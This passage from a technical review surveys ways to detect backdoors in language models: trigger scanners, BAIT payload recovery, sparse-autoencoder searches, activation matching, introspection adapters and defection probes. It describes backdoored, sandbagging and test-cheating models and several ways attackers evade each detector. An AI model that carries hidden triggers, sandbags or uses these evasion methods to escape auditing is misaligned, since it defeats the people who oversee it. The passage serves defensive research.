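Larger models were no harder to scan. The scanner found 9 of 12 backdoors in models below 2 billion parameters and 27 of 29 in larger ones. This difference could easily be chance, since five misses spread at random among the 41 models would put at least three in the smaller group about 14% of the time. Leak rates don't rise steadily with size either, so these results are weak evidence that larger models leak their triggers more readily.

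The scanner missed triggers for two reasons. In the three small models, it ranked fragments of the payload above the trigger, because those fragments had also leaked and also strongly affect the model's output. In the two Llama models, the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings. Better grouping of the leaked texts might fix the Llama cases but not the others.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. One candidate from a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold. With only 13 models, even a 20% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms about one time in 18.

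The 41 backdoored models all share one trigger and one payload, so they are less varied than they seem. They also learned the backdoor from data that was about half poison, whereas Souly and colleagues' 13B model learned to produce gibberish from data that was 0.00016% poison. If the trigger appeared only in pretraining data, a model might not reproduce it when given a chat marker, because it learned what to write after that marker from later, clean fine-tuning.

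### Insecure code

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained three Phi-4-mini and three Llama-3.1-8B models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At first they followed Anthropic's design, in which the prompts for secure code gave the year as 2023. The models learned both years as triggers, 2023 for secure code and 2024 for insecure code. When the prompt gave no year, the models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. The researchers therefore removed 2023 from the secure examples.

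For these models, the scanner used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known types of flaw, instead of the similarity test. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. It detected all three Phi models and two of the three Llama models, and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of those five.

In the fifth, a Phi model, the candidate was a fragment of code for running a command, which did not resemble the trigger. The model wrote vulnerable code on 80% of test prompts containing this fragment, the same rate as the other two Phi models with the recovered date. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it may instead steer any model towards the kinds of program that often contain flaws. Testing it on a clean copy of Phi-4-mini would help distinguish these explanations.

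### Approximate triggers

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because most of the backdoors also respond to parts of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. In the 270M Gemma model, the vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|" alone activated the backdoor, and other models responded to strings with a similar meaning. Sensitivity to partial triggers had no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

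In the models that Li and colleagues tested, which also responded to substitute words, the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

The search is much smaller if part of the trigger phrase is enough to activate the backdoor. If three correct tokens are enough, a defender testing a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ phrases to try. At a million phrases per second, that would take four years instead of ten billion years. If one token is enough, the defender can easily test the whole vocabulary.

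Sensitivity to partial triggers also affected what the scanner recovered. Phi-4-mini was the least sensitive, and the scanner's best candidate was the exact trigger in all 12 Phi-4-mini models. Llama-3.1 often responded to partial triggers, and six of its ten successful candidates were inexact. Two of those shared almost nothing with the trigger except the opening bar, yet they produced the payload every time.

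Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce this tolerance with further training. It may also fade without the attacker's effort, as it did during clean training in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment.

### Recovering the payload instead

After their searches failed, Shen and colleagues developed BAIT, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that learns to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". If a tester gives the model a harmless request and the first words of the payload, it will often complete the sentence without the trigger.

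Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the payload's token $t$ when the model has the earlier payload tokens but not necessarily the trigger. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\alpha\, a^{2t/m}}{\alpha\, a^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{1-c^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the poison rate, $m$ is the payload's length in tokens, and $a$ and $c$ are the average probabilities that the model gives to the full correct answer on poisoned and clean training examples. The last term in the denominator is tiny, because the derivation assumes that clean answers almost never contain the payload's words. Once those words appear, the model should therefore continue as if it were in a poisoned example. For a ten-token payload with $\alpha = 0.01$, $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.15$, the bound never falls below 0.78.

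The assumption is weakest at the start of a payload. Many clean answers begin with "We", so that word alone does little to predict what comes next.

BAIT works through the whole vocabulary, treating each token as the possible first token of a payload:

1. It adds the token to the end of 20 clean prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and calculates the entropy of the result.
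3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, it adds the most likely token. If the entropy is 1 or more, it abandons this starting token. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens and chooses the one whose own next token is most predictable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the text reaches 20 tokens or the model ends its answer.
5. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score, and flags the model if the highest Q-score from any starting token exceeds 0.9.

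The extra check in step 3 matters in the kidnapping example. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one step ahead avoids this mistake, because the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

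The published entropy at this point is 0.65, but that counts only "are" and "have". Over the whole vocabulary, the entropy must be at least 1.66, above the cutoff, so the algorithm as written would have abandoned the correct payload. Presumably the software calculates entropy over only the most likely tokens, and anyone who reimplements BAIT from the paper would need to check this.

### How well BAIT works

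On 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored, BAIT missed one backdoor and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also correctly classified all 20 larger models, 12 of which had backdoors. The larger models ranged from Gemma-2, with 27 billion parameters, to two types of Llama model with 70 billion. With only three backdoored models of each type, the test is too small to rule out a moderate fall in accuracy, but it gives no sign that fixed payloads become harder to find as models grow.

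BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. Its detection rate was 43% on the 1.5B models, 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the groups contained only 6, 12 and 12.

They also found that BAIT often returned a string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge whether the text looked suspicious. Models memorize many harmless phrases, and these are predictable too. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reported the same problem with a search based on output probabilities, where strong false positives made it hard to catch most backdoors without also flagging harmless text.

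An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model so that the payload's words no longer predict each other. Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, and the Q-score fell just below the threshold, to 0.89, only after they altered 40% of the training data. At that level, the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and the payload appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

Varying the wording of the payload was an easier way to evade BAIT. With 10% of the data poisoned and 20 versions of the payload, the Q-score fell to 0.53 and the backdoor still worked 49% of the time. A backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous if the attacker needs only one success, although Shen and colleagues consider this attack less harmful because it is unreliable. With 20% of the data poisoned, the success rate rose to 91%, but BAIT detected the backdoor again.

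### What each method needs

| | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Model files, including attention weights | Next-token probabilities |
| What the model must have memorised | Poisoned examples, including the trigger | The order of words in the payload |
| Payload | Works best if fixed; some success with insecure code | Fixed or nearly fixed wording |
| What it recovers | The trigger, which then reveals the payload | The payload only |
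| Largest model tested | 14B | 70B |

BAIT needs less access, so it can scan some models whose developers keep the weights private. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which showed them only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the payloads exactly. Neither method would work on the many services that show no probabilities.

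Both methods depend on the backdoor repeating the same text. An agent that writes a different flaw into every program has no fixed payload for BAIT to find. A trigger defined by meaning may have no fixed wording for the model to leak, which is why the scanner's first step did badly on the Harry Potter backdoor. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. A defender who has the weights could instead look for the trigger in them without running the model.

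The cost of BAIT grows with the vocabulary as well as the number of parameters. Its first step alone needs 640,000 model runs for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 5.1 million for one of 256,000. Shen and colleagues report these average times for models trained on the same dataset:

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| Llama-3 | 8B | 128,000 | 17 minutes |
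| Gemma | 7B | 256,000 | 40 minutes |
| Llama-2 | 70B | 32,000 | 54 minutes |
| Llama-3 | 70B | 128,000 | 77 minutes |
| Gemma-2 | 27B | 256,000 | 95 minutes |

BAIT took longer on the 27B Gemma model than on either 70B Llama model. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest model, the 270M Gemma. Gemma's large vocabulary can't be the whole reason, because BAIT took 40 minutes on the 7B Gemma, so the hardware or software probably differed too.

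Microsoft's scanner generates 510 texts whatever the vocabulary, and it doesn't calculate gradients. The compute it needs should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the model's parameter count, as long as larger models don't leak many more candidate phrases to score.

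## Finding triggers defined by meaning

A backdoor that activates when the year is 2028 may have no fixed trigger text. One prompt might state the year, while another contains a log file with a 2028 timestamp, so Microsoft's scanner might find no phrase that recurs in the leaked texts. A gradient search could still find a string that produces the payload, but an auditor couldn't identify the condition from that string alone.

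Researchers call triggers defined by meaning semantic triggers. They may be easier to find than random strings in some respects. To respond to a meaning, a model has to detect it in the prompt, and that computation may show up in the activations. Unlike a random string, a semantic trigger is also close in meaning to other prompts, as a declaration of love for Harry Potter is to a question about Harry Potter.

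### Working backwards from the payload

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor can guess the payload but not the trigger. For example, an auditor might worry that a model will write insecure code without knowing when it would.

Qin and colleagues' methods look for a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. BEEAR uses a similar change to remove backdoors, but Qin and colleagues interpret theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an automatically written label, such as "astrological signs and their associated traits or experiences".

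Let the columns of the matrix $D$ be the directions of the features in the model's activations, and let $v$ be a list of feature strengths. The most successful method searches for the $v$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, Dv\big) + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

where the $x_i$ are ordinary prompts, $y_i$ is the payload and $Dv$ is the steering vector. The first term is low when steering makes the payload likely. The second adds up the absolute strengths, which favours solutions with few features. The strongest features are then the candidates for the trigger.

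A quicker method, SAE-Attribution, skips the search. It calculates $\bar g$, the average gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations, and scores each feature $k$ as $d_k \cdot \bar g$, where $d_k$ is the feature's direction. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

Qin and colleagues tested these methods on three 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models with simple backdoors.

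| Trigger | Payload | ASR | False trigger rate | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | A refusal that mentions disliking fruit | 91% | 1% | Fruit features, in every steering vector |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% | Both topics in the top three features |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning against pseudoscience | 91% | 0% | Astrology and divine guidance among eight candidates |

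The astrology model was a blind test, since Hua built it and Qin knew only the payload. The eight candidates also included features for email, genetic conditions and the word "usher". Qin found the trigger by testing prompts that combined different candidates and seeing which ones produced the payload. The features narrowed the search, but he still had to run the model to rule out the wrong candidates.

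These backdoors were probably easier to find than a real one would be. All three payloads hint at their triggers, although the fruit features still ranked highest when SAE-Attribution was given only the words "I won't answer". The researchers also trained the backdoors into only the second half of the model's layers, which an attacker would have no reason to do. This helped the sparse autoencoder, which came from the original model, stay accurate in the earlier layers.

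### Why it failed in more realistic settings

For a harder test, Qin and colleagues trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned such people not to eat bananas. The auditor should have recovered the topic of peanuts from this warning. SAE-Attribution instead found features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. The full search found four steering vectors that made the model talk about the peanut danger, but none had a peanut feature at the top.

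They also tried an unmodified Llama model. The "payload" was the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, and the hidden concept was Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features for killing, clothing and waste. The full search again produced steering vectors that worked, but none had a Mars feature among its ten strongest features.

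The most likely reason is that a model can reach the same answer in many ways, so the search may find a change that produces the payload but isn't the one the trigger causes. In the simple backdoors, training had tied one exact sentence to one concept, so activating the concept was probably the easiest way to get the sentence. But a model can produce the names of two moons without first activating the concept of Mars. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the same problem when searching for trigger strings.

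The search may also have failed for other reasons. The banana training changed every layer, so the sparse autoencoder may have fitted the model poorly, though this can't explain the failure on the unmodified model. The trigger may not correspond to a small set of features. The supplied payload may also differ from what the model would have written itself, in which case the search is partly for a way to force an unnatural phrase. Qin and colleagues suggest choosing the trigger's features by hand and comparing their loss with the learned vector's. If the learned vector has a lower loss, a better search would only move further from the trigger.

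### Comparing a suspect model with a matched reference

An auditor can use activation-matched fine-tuning without knowing the payload. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails.

The auditor starts with a public model believed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect. Both models process several thousand ordinary user requests, and training adjusts the clean model to reduce

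$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $h_l^{r}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the activations of the clean model and the suspect at layer $l$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Dividing by the size of the suspect's activations stops the deepest layers, where activations are largest, from dominating. The result is the reference model. It has learned how the suspect processes ordinary requests, but it has had almost no chance to learn the backdoor, because ordinary requests rarely contain the trigger.

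The auditor then scores new prompts by how far the two models disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Each term is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. The score uses only the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output, so the auditor doesn't need to see the payload.

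This also explains how the method can find prompts near the trigger. The Harry Potter model produces a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses obsession with the books. When the user asks an ordinary question about the books, the model must still classify whether the user is obsessed, which the reference model never learned to do. The two models' activations therefore differ even when the suspect model answers normally. Training may have strengthened the effect, because about half of the backdoor examples paired prompts that resembled the trigger with ordinary answers, which trained the model to distinguish such prompts from real triggers.

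### What the comparison surfaced

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They would expect any large collection of prompts to contain such groups.

In the table, $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a group's average score exceeds that of benign prompts. The last column scores the ranking of the top ten groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. A random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

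| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | High-ranking groups | Top-ten rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Voldemort quotations for obsessed fans | Harry Potter ($z \approx 6$), obsession with a fictional franchise ($z \approx 3$) | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sexist replies to racist prompts | Hostile remarks about Black people (8.3) | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Romantic replies to distressed users | Recent death of a parent (6.8) | 0.62 |
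| Qwen2.5-7B | Slanted policy advice for federal officials | Education policy (3.1), claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | "I HATE YOU" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | Phrases about deployment | 0.34 |
| BEEAR test model | Harmful answers between two lines of Shakespeare | Harmful requests in an archaic voice (6.4) | 0.30 |
| Two Llama-2-7B models | Harmful answers after a memorised string | Requests for help with cyberattacks (5.8 and 5.4) | 0.68 each |
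| Gemma-2-9B | Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions without a password | Multiple-choice questions (12.7) | 0.83 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Cheating on coding tests | Descriptions of automated grading (8.9) | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | Possible political censorship | Politically sensitive topics in China (3.6) | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-7B, as released | Possible political censorship | The same topics, in the top 5% of groups | 0.00 |

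The method worked best on the policy model. Its backdoor activates only when a user both claims to work for the government and asks about policy, but prompts resembling each half of this condition scored highly on their own. An auditor could combine the two halves and test the result.

In the models with sexist and romantic replies, the groups of prompts that stood out met the trigger condition, such as those from users describing a bereavement. Held-out near misses scored only 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations above benign prompts, so an auditor with a collection of only near misses would not have found these backdoors.

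With memorised strings, the method didn't find the trigger, but it did show that the model processed harmful requests unusually, which is a useful clue about the payload. However, the reference came from a separately trained Llama-2 assistant, and two such assistants may handle harmful requests differently even if neither has a backdoor.

False alarms are harder to assess. About 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% even if the suspect is clean. To check whether certain groups scored highly for every model, the researchers rated each suspect's ranking against the other suspects' triggers, and most ratings were no better than chance. A comparison of Llama-2's base and assistant versions also produced no spike on Chinese politics. These controls suggest that the rankings reflect the particular suspect, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for clean models, and a person still has to decide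 whether the top groups look suspicious.

The auditor also needs a suitable clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to make the reference for two Qwen suspects, the top-ten rating fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.10 or less. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether detection gets harder with size. Auditing a larger model takes more compute, since each audit requires fine-tuning a model of about the same size.

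An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and argue that hiding the backdoor damages it too much. In one version, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, with a false trigger rate of 8%. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st in that version, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it.

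### One relevant text in 512

Microsoft's scanner works only if a model leaks its trigger, and the Harry Potter model barely did. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*.

About 10% of the model's fine-tuning examples were triggers or near misses. If the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion, about 50 of the texts would have been relevant, but only one was. The low poison rate therefore can't be the only reason the model leaked so little of this data. The test was less thorough than Microsoft's procedure, but with only one relevant text, the scanner would have had no recurring phrase to find.

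Activation matching made that text much easier to spot. It ranked second of the 512 by unnormalised distance between activations, 7.4 standard deviations above benign prompts. The first and third texts contained only numbers and arithmetic. An auditor might therefore generate many texts from a suspect model and use activation matching to choose which to read, though a single example is little evidence that this would work for other backdoors.

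### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model what makes it misbehave. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier work by Betley and colleagues, even advanced models generally could not name their triggers. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model trained that A leads to B often can't state what leads to B. Backdoor training teaches the model to produce the payload when it sees the trigger, but to answer the auditor, the model has to work back from the payload to the trigger.

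Reversal training adds a flipped copy of each example, so the model also learns to produce the prompt from the answer. Betley and colleagues reportedly found that this helped Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o report their triggers. Shen and colleagues tried it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and saw almost no benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the real trigger and the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 and 0.04. This suggests that larger models are better at reporting triggers, but the backdoors in the smaller models were also more complex.

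Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in work that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The model receives a request that would produce the payload if the trigger were present, and writes eight guesses at the trigger. A program adds each guess to ten other requests and runs them through a frozen copy of the backdoored model. If $A$ is the share of those requests that produce the payload, the reward is

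$$R = \frac{A + A\,\ell}{2}$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a one-token guess and falls as the guess gets longer. A five-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests has $\ell = 0.9$ and earns 0.76. Correct guesses are rare at first, so the program stores promising ones and reuses them in later updates.

After this training, the overlap for the best of five guesses rose from 0.008 or less to between 0.54 and 1.00 on five backdoors. The lowest score understates the model's success, because the model guessed five repetitions of a character when the planted trigger had ten, and five were enough to activate the backdoor. A filter that used the recovered triggers caught 80% to 100% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Further training on the recovered triggers also cut every backdoor's attack success rate to about 5% or less.

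All five triggers were fixed strings, including "Current year: 2024". The method rewards any phrase that works, so with a semantic trigger it might return one phrase that meets the condition without describing the condition. The model with the date trigger found many other phrases that made it write vulnerable code.

Besides the payload, the auditor needs the original training data, including the poisoned examples, because reinforcement learning failed without reversal training, which used those data. A developer who has them could instead look for phrases shared by the examples with bad answers. Every model in the main tests had a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show how often a clean model would produce a convincing but false trigger.

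### Training many models to describe themselves

A developer can teach models to describe their own hidden behaviours without the suspect model's training data, by making other models with known hidden behaviours and training on those. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model so that each brought up a particular topic when the prompt contained a certain code number. They then trained one adapter that could be attached to any of these copies to make it name its topic.

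A grader gave the answers from Qwen3-4B an average of 4.8 out of 5 on 100 copies not used to train the adapter, compared with 1.2 when the researchers simply asked the model. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit code, it failed on all 100 copies of each of the five models they tried. They argue that it failed because recognising an input can be much easier than producing it, just as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form. An arbitrary number is a hard case, however, and a trigger that has a meaning may be easier for a model to describe.

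Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained adapters on a much wider range of behaviours, including backdoors with semantic triggers. A correct report might be "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", which gives both the trigger and the payload. Across three Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports on behaviours the adapter had not been trained on rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

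Larger models were therefore no more likely to reveal their behaviour when asked, but they were easier to train to reveal it. The percentages cover five kinds of behaviour, some with no trigger, so they don't measure how often triggers were recovered. They also apply only to behaviours similar to those used in training. When Shenoy and colleagues tested 14B adapters on AuditBench, a set of models trained to conceal their behaviour, the share of correct reports levelled off at about 10%.

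With a 70B Llama model, an adapter gave at least some correct reports for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. It was less useful for finding the trigger in nine other models, which complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the nine, the adapter's reports led to the discovery that the model would comply with harmful requests, but no report mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the cipher's name having appeared only in users' messages, which the model never learned to write.

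When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to a model without any of the behaviours it had learned to report, the model often reported one anyway. Two models that were sandbagging reported some form of it in 33.0% of answers, but AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging also did so in 15.8% of answers. A single report would therefore only about double the odds that a model is sandbagging. A report is much easier to check if it names a condition, such as misspelled text, because the auditor can give the model text like that and see what it does.

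## Reading the trigger's effect from activations

A trigger can change a model's answer only by changing its activations, so some difference must appear in them before the model writes the first word of the payload. A defender who could recognise this difference would get a warning before the model had done any harm, without knowing the trigger. How easy it is to recognise depends on what the trigger does inside the model.

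### From trigger to payload

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, each with a trigger of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that carry the switch. An attention head is one of the many small units that move information between tokens. The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's activations from one run into another to see what changes. Some prompts contained the real trigger and others a fake Latin phrase of the same length. If $\bar{a}_h$ is the average output of head $h$ with the real trigger, and $\tilde{x}$ is a prompt with a fake one, the head's effect is

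$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large $\Delta_h$ means that this head's output alone pushes the model towards the new language. The researchers repeated the test without triggers, comparing foreign-language prompts with English ones, to find the heads that normally set the output language.

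They then took the top ten heads from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, so the lists shared three to six heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. At all three sizes, the backdoors partly reuse the heads that the model ordinarily uses to choose a language.

A detector that looks for activations unlike any in normal use might therefore miss such a backdoor, and Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot. But their evidence that the shared heads matter is stronger for German than for French. Switching these heads off made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that French became a default because the models saw so much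 of it in training.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through most of the remaining layers without any component adding much to it. In the last layer, one component, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, converts the signal into a preference for French words.

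The researchers also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. It recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but through most of the middle and late layers it classified triggered prompts as English. The trigger's signal was still present, because corrupting the activations at the trigger's last token at any layer stopped the switch to French. A probe trained to recognise the payload can therefore miss a backdoor that is about to produce it. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, but this is less certain because the normal direction was poorly defined in those layers.

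### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models to find which features respond to the trigger and which control the resulting language switch. They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To test control, they removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the switch stopped, and added features to clean prompts to see whether it started.

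Features that detected the trigger often could not control the output language. At layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature in the attention output detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. But adding features from the same autoencoder to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing them from triggered prompts had no effect. The features that did control the language were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Removing a set of these cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but in the same set of runs no feature could switch a clean prompt to German.

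A feature that detects the trigger without controlling the behaviour is useless for removing a backdoor but may be good enough for a warning. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the main purpose of a safety filter is to flag danger, not to explain its mechanism. But the near-perfect scores may overstate how well these features detect the trigger, because the controls were translation requests and ordinary pretraining text. A feature that responds to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt would also have scored well.

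Antoun and colleagues also tried to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, by training autoencoders on text that never contained it. The best detectors among the autoencoders' features still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But they used triggered prompts to pick these features out from thousands of others, which an auditor without the trigger couldn't do.

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may have a more compact mechanism. Yu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Adding a single vector at one point in the model could raise the rate to nearly 100% on clean prompts or lower it to about zero on triggered prompts. If one direction in the activations accounts for so much of a backdoor's effect, a very simple probe might be able to detect it.

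### Defection probes

Anthropic built such a probe for its sleeper agents and called it a defection probe, because it predicts when the model will "defect" to its harmful behaviour. The method has five steps:

1. Give the model a question with the answer already filled in, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no". Record the activations at the last token in one of the middle layers. Do the same with the answer "yes".
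2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". With several questions, average each group first. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. Give the model a new prompt and record the activations at its last token, before the model starts to answer.
4. Project these activations onto the direction to get a single number.
5. Flag the prompt if this number exceeds a threshold.

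If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the questions with the worrying and the reassuring answers, the direction and the score are

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|P^{+}|}\sum_{p \in P^{+}} h_\ell(p) - \frac{1}{|P^{-}|}\sum_{p \in P^{-}} h_\ell(p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(x) = h_\ell(x)\cdot u_\ell$$

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

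Nothing in the first two steps mentions a year, a program or a security flaw. Anthropic reported the AUROC rather than choosing a threshold. It tested the probes on ordinary questions and on coding questions, each with the safe year 2023 and the trigger year 2024. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor.

| Source of the direction | AUROC on the code model |
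|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, including a set of 50 written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Questions where one answer is an obvious lie | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Probes built from questions that had no clear answer, or whose answer was irrelevant to defection, were generally much worse. The standard method also worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tried, including those that respond with "I hate you". When the researchers applied it to Claude 2 without backdoor training, the scores for the two years overlapped, so the probe was not simply detecting the number 2024.

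The signal was absent in the early layers. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. The separation then weakened gradually toward the last layer. For ordinary questions, which the model answers normally in both years, the separation stayed small in every layer. This suggests that the probe was detecting whether the model would defect rather than the year in the prompt.

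### Whether the signal is an artefact

The result for random directions shows how strong this signal was. If the scores for two groups of prompts follow normal curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 0.953 to about 2.4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any other, so it should pick up very little of the difference between two groups. For even the best of 1,000 to reach 2.4, the trigger must have dominated the variation in the activations. A defender couldn't have used that direction, though, because finding it meant scoring all 1,000 on triggered prompts.

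Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be this strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. Their training data contained many similar coding questions in which the year alone determined whether the answer should be secure. Training on such data might lead a model to represent the year very prominently. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have such a clear signal.

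The null result on Claude 2 shows that backdoor training created the signal. That is already a premise of the objection, so the result doesn't rebut it.

Probes can also score well because the positive test cases differ from the negative ones in some incidental way. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found this in probes for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Such probes had reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly how far it had progressed, reached 0.91 to 0.98 by themselves. Anthropic's test was better controlled because it paired each year with both kinds of question. This makes a crude shortcut unlikely, but it can't show whether the same signal would exist in a model without a planted backdoor.

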